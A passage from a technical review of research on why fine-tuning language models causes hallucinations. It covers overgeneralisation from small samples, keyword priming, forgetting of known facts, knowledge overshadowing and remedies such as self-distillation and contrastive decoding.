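The proof does not fully cover even the small model. For separate matrices, Huang and colleagues show that gradient descent moves towards a table that meets the usual conditions for a minimum. The bound applies to the true minimum, and they conjecture but do not prove that the table is that minimum. They also hold the attention weights fixed in this part of the proof. When attention can change during training, they prove only that the merged version fails. The success of the small model with separate matrices suggests that these gaps may not matter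 much in practice.

### Is "Raul codes in Java" an error?

In the experiments, the model's inference agrees with everything it was shown. The text gives the programming language of four people in the group, and all four use the same one. Someone who knew only this, and that five languages were possible, could estimate the chance that the next member uses the same language with Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary case for each possibility. The estimate would be (4 + 1)/(4 + 5), or 56%. The other four groups are just as uniform, which should raise it further.

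The scoring also counts the inferred answer as correct. Huang and colleagues assigned a programming language to every invented person, and a low mean rank means that the model found it. Because the people are invented, no real fact contradicts the inferred answer, so the experiment doesn't contain the false answers that define an overgeneralisation error. It shows that models readily form a link that would cause errors if they applied it to people for whom it doesn't hold.

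Whether the model's answer is likely to be true depends on how often the link between the two facts holds among the people it will be asked about. Whether the link is causal is only a rough guide to how often it holds. A surname does not cause a birthplace, yet it can be good evidence for one. Living in Paris can lead someone to learn French, but a person can live there for years without speaking it.

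Mehri and Schütze defend this kind of inference more generally. If a woman called Mary grew up in France, attended French schools and writes books in French, a model should in their view assume that her native language is French, even if no text says so or strictly implies it. They think it may be misguided to expect a model to state only what its training text states or logically implies, because inferences like the one about Mary are part of what makes a model useful.

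But Mary's case rests on several pieces of evidence and on a rule that holds for millions of people. The link from Brazil to Assembly rests on four people, and general knowledge counts against it, since programmers in any country use many languages. A careful person would suspect that the four had something else in common, such as an employer. The wrong-language test shows the problem most clearly. Gemma very probably knew what people in Tokyo speak, yet after four examples per city it ranked the wrong language first for at least 81% of the new people. (If it had failed for more than 19%, the mean rank would have been above 0.19.)

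A better test of error would use links that hold only sometimes. The researchers could give four people from Brazil the same programming language and assign languages to the other 16 at random. A well-calibrated model might still favour the shared language, but if it gave that language as fact for all 16, most of its answers would be false. The researchers could also vary how many of the examples agree, to measure how closely a model's confidence follows the evidence.

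### One mechanism, or two?

Huang and colleagues infer a shared mechanism from similar behaviour, but a model can get "Raul speaks French" from its existing knowledge about Paris. In Feng and colleagues' test, OLMo reached a mean rank of 0.00 without any examples that linked people to languages. A model can get "Daniel Gray codes in Assembly" only from the examples in the fine-tuning text. The near-perfect ranks for real languages may therefore depend little on the kind of learning that produced the results in the other four columns.

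The one-layer model also works differently from how OLMo seems to work. It answers the question about Java without first computing that Raul lives in Paris. Training gives Raul a vector similar to Alice's, and this vector raises the logits of both Paris and Java. This is the second of the two explanations left open for cities and countries, in which the model's whole representation of a person changes. Feng and colleagues' results fit a two-step process in OLMo, with earlier layers linking the name to the city and later layers linking the city to the language or animal.

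Deep models may recall newly learned facts through two separate pathways. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* describes an experiment that copies selected weights from a fine-tuned model into the original while it processes a sentence. The experiment found that one pathway adds information while the model reads the subject's name, and the other retrieves it at the last word before the answer. Sometimes either pathway is enough on its own, and sometimes the model needs both.

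Parts of the theory could still apply to real transformers, which have separate value and output matrices. Saxe and colleagues' analysis also showed that multiplying two layers favours strong shared patterns. But Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the large models with AdamW, which updates weights differently from plain gradient descent. These models also started from pretrained weights and trained for only 100 passes through the data, while the theorem describes the result of training indefinitely. The bound is the same for real and made-up links, so it can't explain why models learned the real ones better or why Qwen failed on some made-up ones.

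Researchers could test the theory on large models by varying the ratio in the bound. They would keep the number of people fixed and give the implication for one, two, four or ten members of each group of 20. According to the theory, the guaranteed margin rises with the square root of the ratio until half the members are in the training text, and then stays level. The check with real names gave the implication for half of the people, a ratio of 1, but it also changed the number of people, the format and the subject matter, so comparing it with the main test would not isolate the effect of the ratio.

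### Would the model actually say it?

A good mean rank does not guarantee that the model would give the inferred answer. If the mean rank is below 1, the assigned answer must come first for some of the people. At 0.19 it comes first for at least 81% of them, but at 0.93 it may come first for only 7%. Mistral's mean rank of 1.15 for colours is possible even if the model never ranks the assigned colour first.

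The measure also compares only the listed candidates. The model might give Assembly a higher probability than the other nine and still be more likely to continue with "his spare time" or an unlisted language. Even ranking first is weak evidence of confidence, because with five candidates an answer can rank first with a probability of 21%.

Mehri and Schütze measure how often the right answer comes first, which is easier to interpret, but they too consider only a fixed list. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* reports a related gap on logical relations such as "if a < b and b < c, then a < c". Models mostly did significantly better than chance, and asking in several ways could bring out the correct answer, but they did not reason consistently on every question. To show that fine-tuning causes hallucinations about people like Raul, an experimenter would have to let the model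 answer freely, allow it to say that it doesn't know, and count how often it states the inferred answer as a fact.

### A new word in unrelated answers

*How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025) examines what models write after learning something new. In one example, a fanciful text about hurricanes ends with the statement that joy is most often associated with the colour vermilion. A model trained on this text described polluted water as "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion". It also began to describe sand and human skin as vermilion.

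The team calls this priming. To measure it, they compare the probability P of the new keyword before and after training, in unrelated prompts on the same theme, such as "The color of sand typically is":

priming score = average of P_after(keyword | prompt) / P_before(keyword | prompt)

If the probability of "vermilion" rises from 0.001 to 0.05 for one prompt and from 0.002 to 0.02 for another, the ratios are 50 and 10, and the score is 30. A very unlikely word can still be unlikely after a large increase, so the team also had a model generate text and counted how often the keyword appeared. The results followed the same pattern.

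The researchers built 1,320 short texts around 12 keywords: three colours, three places, three jobs and three foods. The texts ranged from true facts to stories, falsehoods and randomly shuffled words. They added each text separately to the training of PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. The best predictor of priming was how surprising the keyword was in its new context. Priming occurred when the model gave the keyword a probability below about 1 in 1,000 before training, and there was very little above that threshold. Three presentations of a text, with 20 training steps between them, were enough to produce this relationship.

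This effect differs from the link between Paris and Java. The text about joy contains no rule that would make water vermilion, so the answer doesn't meet the definition of an overgeneralisation error. The model has become more likely to use a certain word wherever a colour would fit. This can't explain Huang and colleagues' main result, because each programming language appears equally often in their training text. It could make all five languages more likely, but it would not lead the model to match Assembly with the people born in Brazil.

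The cause of priming remains unclear. In PaLM 2, priming and memorisation of the text increased together during the first few training steps, as one would expect if a surprising word requires larger changes to the weights, but this did not happen in Gemma or Llama. When Sun and colleagues put the text in the prompt instead of training on it, surprising keywords caused much less priming, which is a reason to supply new facts in the prompt where possible.

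### Limiting the spread

Sun and colleagues found two ways to reduce priming while the model still learned the text. One is to rewrite the text so that the keyword is less surprising. For example, where the original states that ripe bananas are vermilion, the new version first describes them as bright red-orange and then calls this colour vermilion. On the 48 texts that caused the most priming, this reduced the median priming score by 75% in PaLM 2 and by 50% in Gemma and Llama. Plain rewording helped less in PaLM 2, so added variety alone does not explain the improvement there.

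The other remedy is to discard the largest 8% of the weight changes after training on the text. This reduced the median priming score in PaLM 2 by 96%, with similar results for the other two models. PaLM 2 still retained the text and predicted ordinary Wikipedia text as well as before. Sun and colleagues discovered this by accident and don't know why it works. Other methods usually keep the largest changes and discard the rest.

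Neither remedy is known to affect links between two facts about a person. A useful experiment would apply the second remedy to Huang and colleagues' data and compare its effect on inferences about real languages with its effect on inferences from made-up links. If it reduced both equally, it would remove useful answers along with false ones. Merging the value and output matrices would have this drawback in the one-layer model, where it prevents both "Raul speaks French" and "Raul codes in Java".

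Counterexamples are more selective because they weaken the accidental link and leave consistent ones intact. If the training text mentions one Parisian who codes in Java and another who codes in Python, Paris no longer predicts which of the two Raul uses, but a consistent link from Paris to French remains. A developer who fine-tunes a model on staff records could look for attributes that coincide only because the sample is small, and add records in which they don't coincide.

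## How learning new facts damages old ones

Besides leading a model to false conclusions about the people in the new data, fine-tuning can make it wrong about things it used to get right. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, showed this with PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model of the time. They fine-tuned it on short factual questions and tested it on others, varying how many of the training facts were new to it.

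In the most extreme case, all the training facts were new. When the team stopped training early, the model still correctly answered 95.6% of the test questions it had reliably got right beforehand. After 50 passes through the data, it had memorised all the new answers, but the figure had fallen to 55.8%. The model learned new facts much more slowly than familiar ones, so stopping after five to ten passes avoided most of the damage but left most of the new facts unlearned.

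Across their training runs, a simple formula fitted the test accuracy (in percent) well:

accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the share of the training set that consists of known facts the model has fitted so far, and U is the same share for unknown facts. On seven relations absent from the training data, the coefficient of U was −3.0. Learning new facts about the locations of places therefore also made the model slightly worse at answering questions about who founded a company.

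### Known and unknown facts

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, looked for the cause in open models, mainly Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. They sorted facts with a method from the 2024 work, which asks each question many times, with different worked examples in the prompt. It looks at the model's likeliest answer to each prompt and at answers drawn at random from its probabilities:

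- A fact is highly known if the likeliest answer is always correct.
- It is maybe known if the likeliest answer is correct for some prompts only.
- It is weakly known if the likeliest answer is never correct but a random draw sometimes is.
- It is unknown if no answer is ever correct.

The team trained the model on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts about places and creative works, then tested it on other highly known facts. Accuracy rose to 93% in the first one or two passes, as the model picked up the question format, and then fell to 78% as it learned the unknown facts. When the team left the unknown facts out, accuracy ended at 96%, so the new facts caused the loss rather than fine-tuning itself. Accuracy fell further on facts that the model only maybe knew, from about 64% to 43%. In two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, accuracy on highly known facts ended 11 to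 12 points lower with the unknown facts than without them.

### Three explanations and a test

Kaplan and colleagues compare three possible causes:

- **A habit of answering.** Training rewards an answer to every question, even when the model lacks the fact, so it learns to answer without relying on what it knows. This predicts damage whenever the training data contain unknown facts, whatever their subjects are called.
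- **Limited capacity.** New facts take up room and push old ones out. The damage should be spread widely and grow with the number of new facts.
- **Interference.** The model represents similar subjects with similar vectors, so a change to one also affects its neighbours. Only new subjects that resemble old ones should do much damage.

To separate these, they invented places and taught the model which country each one is in. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both sets used the same question wording and the same real countries as answers, and the model learned all the new facts in both cases.

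Training on 10,000 city-like names lowered accuracy on known places by about 10 points, and training on a million lowered it by 38. Random identifiers lowered accuracy by only 0 to 4 points at every scale, including a million. Replacing the real countries with invented ones hardly changed these results, so the damage depends on the name of the place and not on the answer. The team also made intermediate names by swapping one or two pieces of a city-like name for random ones. Accuracy fell more when the names' vectors were closer to those of real cities before training.

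This is strong evidence against a lack of capacity as the cause. Choosing among 200 countries takes less than 8 bits, so even with extra bits to tell the names apart, a million such facts should take up little of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The test is weaker evidence about what happens when a model is full.

The habit explanation is harder to dismiss because the test rules out only a habit that affects all questions equally. The model could still have learned to answer carelessly only when a name looks like a place. Similar place names also don't seem enough to explain the damage to untrained relations, which Gekhman and colleagues took as a sign of a learned habit.

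A habit of answering is a more convincing explanation for what models say about subjects they never knew than for the loss of old facts. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) edited a set of instruction data to remove claims that the base model could not consistently recall. After training on the edited data, Qwen 3 4B wrote biographies in which Wikipedia supported 56.2% of the claims, up from 36.0%. But it refused to write 252 of the 500 biographies, compared with 4 before, and the number of supported claims fell by half. The model had mostly learned when not to answer, which is different from keeping old facts intact.

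### How overlapping vectors produce an error

Kaplan and colleagues explain interference with an associative memory, a matrix W that links a vector for each subject to a vector for its answer. If k is the subject's vector and u the answer's, the score of the answer is uᵀWk. One training step on a new fact changes the matrix by

ΔW = η(u_new − ū)k_newᵀ

Here η is the learning rate, u_new is the vector of the correct answer, and ū is the average of all answer vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities. For an old subject with vector k_old, the step changes every score in proportion to k_new · k_old. If the two vectors are at right angles, this product is zero and the old subject's scores do not change.

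Suppose there are only two countries, with answer vectors at right angles, and three places:

- Milan has the vector (1, 0).
- Bergadena has the vector (0.8, 0.6), so its overlap with Milan is 0.8.
- Loc_fcfb46ee has the vector (0, 1), so its overlap with Milan is 0.

The memory starts with one fact, that Milan is in Italy. Training then places one of the new names in Greece and continues until Greece leads Italy by 1 point for that name:

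| New fact | Milan's score for Italy | Milan's score for Greece |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Bergadena is in Greece | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Loc_fcfb46ee is in Greece | 1.00 | 0.00 |

To teach the model that Bergadena is in Greece, training has to raise the town's score for Greece by 0.9 and lower its score for Italy by 0.9. Milan's overlap with Bergadena is 0.8, so Milan's scores shift by 0.8 times as much, or 0.72 each, and the model then places Milan in Greece. In this example, that error occurs whenever the overlap is above about 0.62.

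A real model has vectors with many more dimensions, so a single new fact will seldom flip an old one, but the effects of many facts add up. The team's approximate formula for the chance of forgetting an old fact is

P(forget) ≈ g(m / (η√(S/d))), where S = Σ (k_new · k_old)²

The sum runs over all new facts, d is the number of dimensions, m is the right answer's lead before training, and g is a decreasing function. Forgetting is more likely with more new facts, more overlap, or a smaller lead. The effect of the lead would explain why facts that the model only maybe knew were damaged more.

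The formula ranks the damage correctly when the number of new facts is fixed, and the team uses it only for that. When the numbers differ, inserting the measured similarities directly can give the wrong order. In the model's last layer, random identifiers had an average cosine of 0.45 with real cities, compared with 0.71 for city-like names. A million identifiers would therefore give S a value of at least 200,000, while 10,000 city-like names could give at most 10,000. Yet the identifiers did less damage. Presumably much of the measured similarity comes from something all the names share, and only the remaining overlap matters.

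The derivation also assumes that the subjects' vectors stay fixed during training, but in the middle layer the vectors of known places moved by a cosine distance of about 0.11 when the model learned city-like names and 0.05 when it learned identifiers. The damage could therefore come from changes to the vectors as well as changes to the memory that takes them as input.

### A rival account based on attention

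Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose a different mechanism in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on invented biographies and found that learning new facts weakened the model's attention to the person's name in the question. A model that attends less to the name uses less information about the person when it picks an answer. When they added a penalty that kept the attention outputs close to their original values, the model lost less accuracy on the kind of fact it had been learning.

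In these experiments, the damage depended more on wording than on meaning. After the model learned new facts through one reasoning task, its accuracy fell by 16.6 points on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and by 6.7 points on tasks with the same meaning but different wording.

Zucchet and colleagues also considered attention as a cause of the damage and mostly ruled it out. When they fine-tuned their small model on facts about new people, its accuracy on the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, while its attention patterns remained stable. They also reproduced the main effects in a toy network without attention. Attention may still contribute in larger models, but it does not seem to be necessary for the damage to occur.

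Shared wording is not enough to cause much damage either, since names like Bergadena and names like Loc_fcfb46ee appeared in the same question and only one kind did much harm. The training mix may explain part of the disagreement. Dang and colleagues found much more damage when the training data contained no known facts of the same type, but the data in the test of invented places probably included some.

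### Does Milan move to Greece?

A model that forgets where Milan is could give any wrong country. If it names Greece because it has just learned that Bergadena is in Greece, it has extended the new fact to a similar case. If it names an unrelated country, the new facts have only overwritten the old one.

Kaplan and colleagues illustrate their result with Milan and Bergadena, but they measured how many answers became wrong, not which countries the model named instead. The associative memory predicts that wrong answers will tend somewhat towards the newly taught ones. One version of their experiment could test this directly. Its new places belonged to invented countries with random labels, and accuracy on real places still fell by 41 points. If the model gives one of those labels for Milan, the answer must come from the new data.

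The closest evidence from fine-tuning is the "vermilion" experiment by Sun and colleagues, in which the new word displaced answers the model had given with high confidence. The effect was much weaker for questions on other themes, such as jobs or countries. So new answers can displace old ones of the same kind, at least when a model sees one odd text several times.

Knowledge editing, which changes a model's weights directly to replace a single fact, produces similar errors. In *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025), the edited GPT-J wrongly gave the newly taught answer in more than half of the test cases where the edited subject appeared in the prompt. The parallel is weaker because those prompts named the edited subject, whereas a question about Milan does not mention Bergadena.

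Even if the model did start placing Milan in Greece, the error would be a spillover from one or a few facts, not overgeneralisation as defined here. The team spread the invented places roughly evenly over many countries, so the data contain no rule that places with such names are in Greece. If a company's records put hundreds of new sites in Greece, those records would contain a real regularity, and the same overlap between vectors could then produce true overgeneralisation.

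"Overwriting" may also be too strong a word, because the old facts may still be in the model. Dang and colleagues trained a model on new facts, then finished with a small number of known ones. Accuracy recovered even for kinds of fact that this last stage did not cover. The model could hardly have relearned those facts from examples about something else, so it had probably kept them but lost the ability to retrieve them.

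### Remedies and their costs

The most effective remedy that Kaplan and colleagues tested is self-distillation. They first train the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learns the question format, and keep a frozen copy. They then train it on known and unknown facts together, with a penalty for moving away from the copy's probabilities:

loss = prediction loss + λ · KL(copy ‖ model), with λ = 1

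KL is a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero when they are identical. The penalty uses only the fine-tuning examples, so it needs no access to the original training data. The table compares it with other methods:

| Method | New facts learned | Known facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Penalty on changes to the weights | 94.9% | 80.9% |
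| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Training only the attention layers | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| No new facts in the data | – | 95.8% |

Self-distillation loses about 2 points from the 93% peak, compared with 15 for ordinary fine-tuning. But the model learns slightly fewer new facts, takes somewhat longer to learn them, and needs a second copy of itself running during training. The penalty might also make the model's confident mistakes harder to correct.

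Applying the penalty only to the probabilities of the copy's 76 most likely tokens at each position worked as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary. The loss was about 3 points in the test with 10,000 city-like names, compared with about 10 points when the penalty was applied to 76 random tokens or not used at all. The most likely tokens presumably include the rival countries, whose relative scores decide the answer.

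Training only the attention layers reduces forgetting because the model then learns almost no new facts. This suits a developer who wants to teach a format or style, but is useless for adding knowledge. In the two larger models, training all the attention weights still caused forgetting, so the team had to restrict training to one of the attention matrices.

Gekhman and colleagues replaced the training answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". When half of the training facts were unknown, the model was right on 61.8% of the questions it answered, and this accuracy did not fall with longer training. But at the early stopping point it answered only 58.7% of the questions, so it got about 36% of all questions right, compared with 43% after ordinary fine-tuning. Wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22% of all questions.

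Lists of bare facts are unusual training data, so Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses. A larger model judged how often its responses were better than reference answers:

| Method | Preferred to the reference | Known facts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.5% | 79.5% |
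| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

Ordinary fine-tuning does much less damage here. It lowers the model's score by 2.6 points from its level before fine-tuning, or about six of the 229 test questions. The team reports a loss of 7.4 points because it measures from the peak of 86.9% that ordinary fine-tuning reached after three passes. Self-distillation beats ordinary fine-tuning by 13 questions. Its lead in the preference test is within the noise, since that test used only 200 instructions and the untrained model's score varied by 2 points between runs.

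Stopping training after three passes would have protected the known facts about as well as either remedy. But the responses were best after four passes, and by then accuracy on known facts had dropped to 80.3%. Self-distillation lets the developer get the better responses and still protect the known facts.

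## When a common pattern overrides a rarer condition

A model can also get a fact wrong when a prompt contains a condition that is unusual for its topic, even if the training text states the fact correctly and no later training has disturbed it. For example, a model asked to name a famous singer in North Korea may answer Kim Jong Un, who is a politician. He dominates what people write about North Korea, and the model answers as though the word "singer" were missing.

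Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, called this knowledge overshadowing. In their definition, condition A overshadows condition B if adding B barely changes the probability of the answer y:

p(y | A, B) ≈ p(y | A)

In the example, A is "famous in North Korea" and B is "a singer". The team found similar errors in OLMo 7B. Its list of outstanding female AI scientists included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. When asked who was not a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, it named Albert Einstein.

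### Measuring the effect

Largely the same team made the idea measurable a year later. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, consider groups of training statements that share some words. In each group, most statements lead to one answer and a few lead to another. For instance, "Happy New" leads to "Year", but "Happy Groundhog" leads to "Day". They define three quantities:

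- Relative popularity, P, is the number of common statements divided by the number of rare ones.
- Relative length, L, is the length of the whole prompt divided by the length of the part that sets the rare case apart, both counted in tokens.
- The relative hallucination rate, R, is how often the model gives the common answer to a rare prompt, divided by how often it gives that answer to a common prompt.

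If a model answers "Year" to 90% of the common prompts and 45% of the rare ones, R is 50%. An R of 100% means the distinguishing word does not change how often the model gives the common answer.

The prompt "A famous singer in North Korea is" has seven tokens if each word counts as one. Only "singer" sets it apart, and the other six words are shared, so L = (6 + 1)/1 = 7. Adding "a country with a unique political system and limited global interaction" after "North Korea" raises L to 18 without changing the question.

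### The log-linear law

To control P and L exactly, Zhang and colleagues built statements from randomly chosen tokens and trained models on them from scratch. They used ten model designs, from Pythia with 160 million parameters to Llama with 13 billion. They varied P from 2 to 100 and L from 1 to 100, keeping each at 5 when they were not testing it. The statements contain no contradictions, so a model that learned them all would make no errors.

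R rose roughly in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of each quantity:

R(P) = α log(P/P_c)

R(L) = β log(L/L_c)

R(S) = γ log(S/S_c)

S is the number of parameters, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. Under this law, doubling P always adds the same number of percentage points:

R(2P) − R(P) = α log 2

The published curves lie mostly between 20% and 60%. Suppose that R is 20% at P = 2 and 60% at P = 100. Each doubling of P then adds about 7 points, so R is 27% at P = 4 and 34% at P = 8. Going from P = 50 to P = 100 also adds 7 points, although it takes 50 more common statements for every rare one. With these numbers, R would be 13% even if the data were balanced (P = 1).

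Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned existing models on invented facts in ordinary English and compared the error rates with those the law predicted. The tasks covered times, places, gender, negation, arithmetic, logic and altered proverbs. In one example about places, the answer is "Dubai" for five unrelated events and "Istanbul" for a sixth. The predictions had an average relative error of 8.0%, which for a true rate of 50% would mean predicting 46% or 54%.

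That is a good fit, but it probably doesn't mean that one formula predicts every task. In Zhang and colleagues' charts for different model sizes, with P and L both at 5, the rates run from about 15% to 35% for places and from about 35% to 60% for negation. A single line cannot pass through both sets of points, so some of the constants must have differed between tasks. A developer with a new task would need to take a few measurements before using the law to predict a rate, and would also need to know P. The team acknowledges that nobody can yet measure precisely how popular a piece of knowledge is in real text.

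### Where the straight line fails

A rate cannot rise for ever. In the example above, the line reaches 100% at P = 5,000, and in ordinary text some facts are easily 5,000 times as common as others. The law can therefore hold only over a limited range. The results that Zhang and colleagues published in 2024 already show the line bending:

| P | Pythia 1B, random tokens | Llama 2 7B, random tokens | Llama 2 7B, times of events | GPT-J 6B, places of events |
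|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38.9% | 78.5% | 45.7% | 28.8% |
| 25 | 80.3% | 86.2% | 50.4% | 40.2% |
| 50 | 94.7% | 96.3% | 58.8% | 52.4% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 100.0% | 70.5% | 76.0% |

For Pythia, the rate rises by about 31 points per doubling in the first step but only 5 in the last, because it is nearing its maximum. For GPT-J, the increase per doubling grows from about 9 points to 24. An S-shaped curve would fit both patterns better than a straight line, and its middle section would look straight over a narrow range of P. The rates on random tokens are also far higher than those in the 2025 paper, so they must depend on more than P, L and model size.

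One such factor is how long training lasts. In *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of random data to train Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and measured R after every pass through the data. In many of their runs, R climbed to nearly 100% early in training, when the model ignored the rare condition almost completely, and eventually fell to zero, when the model took the condition into account every time.

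Their explanation resembles the account of why networks learn strong patterns before weak ones. Common statements make up most of the loss at first, so the model learns them first. Rare statements then make up a growing share of the remaining loss, and the model starts to learn those too. Huang and colleagues suggest that large language models never finish this second phase for many rare facts, because their training text is so large and varied. This is plausible, but the experiments don't test it directly.

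They also found that a higher P led to a faster recovery, which appears to contradict the law. This is probably because they kept the total number of tokens fixed, so data with a higher P contained fewer rare facts. At six tokens per statement, 2.6 million tokens can hold about 72,000 rare facts at P = 5 but only about 4,300 at P = 100. Zhang and colleagues kept the number of groups fixed instead. The two results are compatible if P determines how strongly the common pattern dominates at first, while the number of rare facts determines how long the model takes to learn them all.

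### Do larger models do worse?

R rises with model size, which is the most surprising part of the law. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress their training data more efficiently and absorb rare facts into common patterns in the process. They point to similar results with altered proverbs, where larger models were more likely to give the usual ending even when instructed to use another.

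Their earlier data give only weak support. On random tokens, the average rate was 77.3% for the smallest Pythia model and 82.1% for the largest, which has 17 times as many parameters. The three sizes in between were all at about 78% to 79%. Phi-2, which is as large as the largest Pythia model, reached 88.7%, so the difference between two designs of equal size was greater than the difference across the whole Pythia family. Training settings also varied with size. In the 2025 fine-tuning experiments, the Pythia and Phi models processed 16 examples per update, whereas GPT-J, Llama 2 7B and Mistral processed one, so these larger models received 16 times as many updates from the same data.

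Huang and colleagues found that larger models started ignoring the rare condition earlier but also recovered faster. A comparison could therefore favour smaller models early in training and larger ones later.

The trend in the 2025 chart probably doesn't continue up to today's largest models. In the chart, R rises from roughly 20% to 40% between 160 million and 13 billion parameters. If it kept rising at this rate, a trillion-parameter model would reach about 60% at P = 5. It would usually miss a condition whose competitor was only five times as common, which is hard to reconcile with how well current models follow detailed instructions.

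Zhang and colleagues give only one example from each of the models that were larger and newer at the time. When the question was short, GPT-4o correctly gave a dead cat in Schrödinger's box a 0% chance of being alive. When a longer description surrounded the word "dead", it answered 50%, as in the usual thought experiment. Qwen named Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian, as a very famous African researcher in machine learning. These examples show that such errors also occurred in larger models, but not that size made them more frequent.

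### Is it overgeneralisation?

Zhang and colleagues argue that overshadowing is a form of overgeneralisation, and their experiments with random tokens support this well. The answer to a rare prompt could be any of tens of thousands of tokens, so if the model picks the one that belongs to the common statements, it almost certainly did so because of the words the prompt shares with them. The error clearly meets the definition at P = 100, but at P = 2 the pattern holds for only two other statements, which is too few to call "many".

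The North Korean singer is a less certain case. A model that had never learned about any North Korean singer might also fall back on the country's most famous person, and then the common pattern would have no stored fact to suppress. Asking the model about Hyon Song-wol, a North Korean singer, would help separate the two explanations.

The team also offers a more general argument, that whatever helps a model generalise from common statements also makes it hallucinate on rare ones. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues measured generalisation by the gradient signal-to-noise ratio. For each weight in the model, this compares the average change that the training examples call for with how much the examples disagree:

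GSNR = (mean gradient)² / variance of the gradient

A high ratio means that most examples push the weight in the same direction, which tends to go with good generalisation. The hallucination rate rose with this ratio as the team increased P or L. But adding more statements with the same answer raises the ratio almost by definition, so a higher P could raise both the ratio and the hallucination rate without one causing the other.

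A better test kept the data the same and strengthened weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero during training. Both the ratio and the hallucination rate rose. The hallucination rate may have risen for another reason, though, because weight decay also makes exceptions harder to store, regardless of its effect on the common pattern.

The 2025 paper adds a mathematical bound on the model's error for the common statements. In simplified form, it holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

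error on new cases ≲ error in training + 2μC + √(ln(1/δ) / 2m)

Here m is the number of common statements, C measures how easily this type of model could fit random answers, and μ gets smaller as L grows. With δ at 0.05, the last term falls from 0.87 for two common statements to 0.12 for a hundred. The model should therefore generalise better from common statements when there are more of them or they share a longer text, and R rises under the same conditions.

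However, the bound concerns only the common statements, and a model can learn a rule well and also learn its exceptions. The recovery that Huang and colleagues observed is a counterexample to any simple link between the bound and R. The number of common statements stayed the same throughout training, so the last term of the bound did too, while R fell from nearly 100% to zero.

The bound also does not lead to a logarithmic law. Doubling the number of common statements from two to four lowers the bound's last term by 0.25, and doubling it from 50 to 100 lowers the term by 0.05, whereas a logarithmic law adds the same amount to R both times. The bound is consistent with strong generalisation and overshadowing having common causes, but the evidence for overgeneralisation comes from the controlled experiments.

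### Are wrong answers more popular than right ones?

If common patterns override rare facts in ordinary use, wrong answers should often be better known than the right ones. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking six models, including Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 and three sizes of Qwen 2.5, who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. They measured an entity's popularity by the number of language editions of Wikipedia that cover it.

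For the five open models, the wrong answer was more popular than the right one in this share of errors:

| Question | Wrong answer more popular | Wrong answer appears more often with the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Film's director | 48–64% | 5–10% |
| Song's performer | 44–60% | 9–16% |
| Player's birthplace | 69–79% | 33–47% |

The last column counts Wikipedia articles that mention both the answer and the film, song or player.

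The figures for films and songs are weaker evidence than they look. If a model picked a wrong director at random from the same pool as the right ones, its pick would be more popular than the right director about half of the time. Even with random picks, the share could be higher than half, because models tend to fail on questions whose right answers are obscure. For GPT-3.5, the median popularity of the right performer was 64 for questions it answered correctly and 31.5 for those it got wrong. When GPT-3.5 named the wrong director, its answers had a median popularity of 5, compared with 21 for the right directors.

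The evidence from birthplaces is more convincing. GPT-3.5's wrong cities had a median popularity of 186, compared with 75 for the right ones. It often repeated the same cities, so only 13% of its wrong birthplaces were distinct, compared with 79% of its wrong directors. This suggests that when a model does not know where a player comes from, it tends to name a large city. The model may be overgeneralising from the many players who do come from large cities, or it may simply be giving a default guess.

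Larger versions of Qwen 2.5 still often replaced a film's director with a more popular one. Among errors about films, the wrong director was more popular than the right one in 56% of cases for the 7-billion-parameter version, 48% for the 14-billion and 55% for the 32-billion. But the larger versions made fewer errors overall, and wrong answers naming a more popular director fell from 44% of all answers about films to 25%, then rose to 31%. This doesn't support the claim that larger models do worse, although nobody controlled what these models had learned, as Zhang and colleagues did in their test.

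Ni and colleagues state that their findings are correlational, and they used Wikipedia counts because they had no access to the models' training data. The counts are still useful for checking answers. A classifier using only the model's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.840. Adding the number of articles that mention both the subject and the answer raised this to 0.877. This number helps to identify answers that are popular in general but have little connection to the film in question.

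### Boosting the word that the model ignored

If a model ignores a word in the prompt, one remedy is to find out what the word contributes and amplify it. Zhang and colleagues do this with CoDA, short for Contrastive Decoding to Amplify Overshadowed Knowledge. It needs no further training and works as follows:

1. Mask one word of the prompt, such as "singer", and have the model predict the next token both with and without it.
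2. Keep only plausible tokens, which are those with at least 1% of the probability of the likeliest token.
3. For each token that is plausible both times, calculate log p(token | full prompt) − log p(token | masked prompt). A negative value means that the token is less likely when the word is present.
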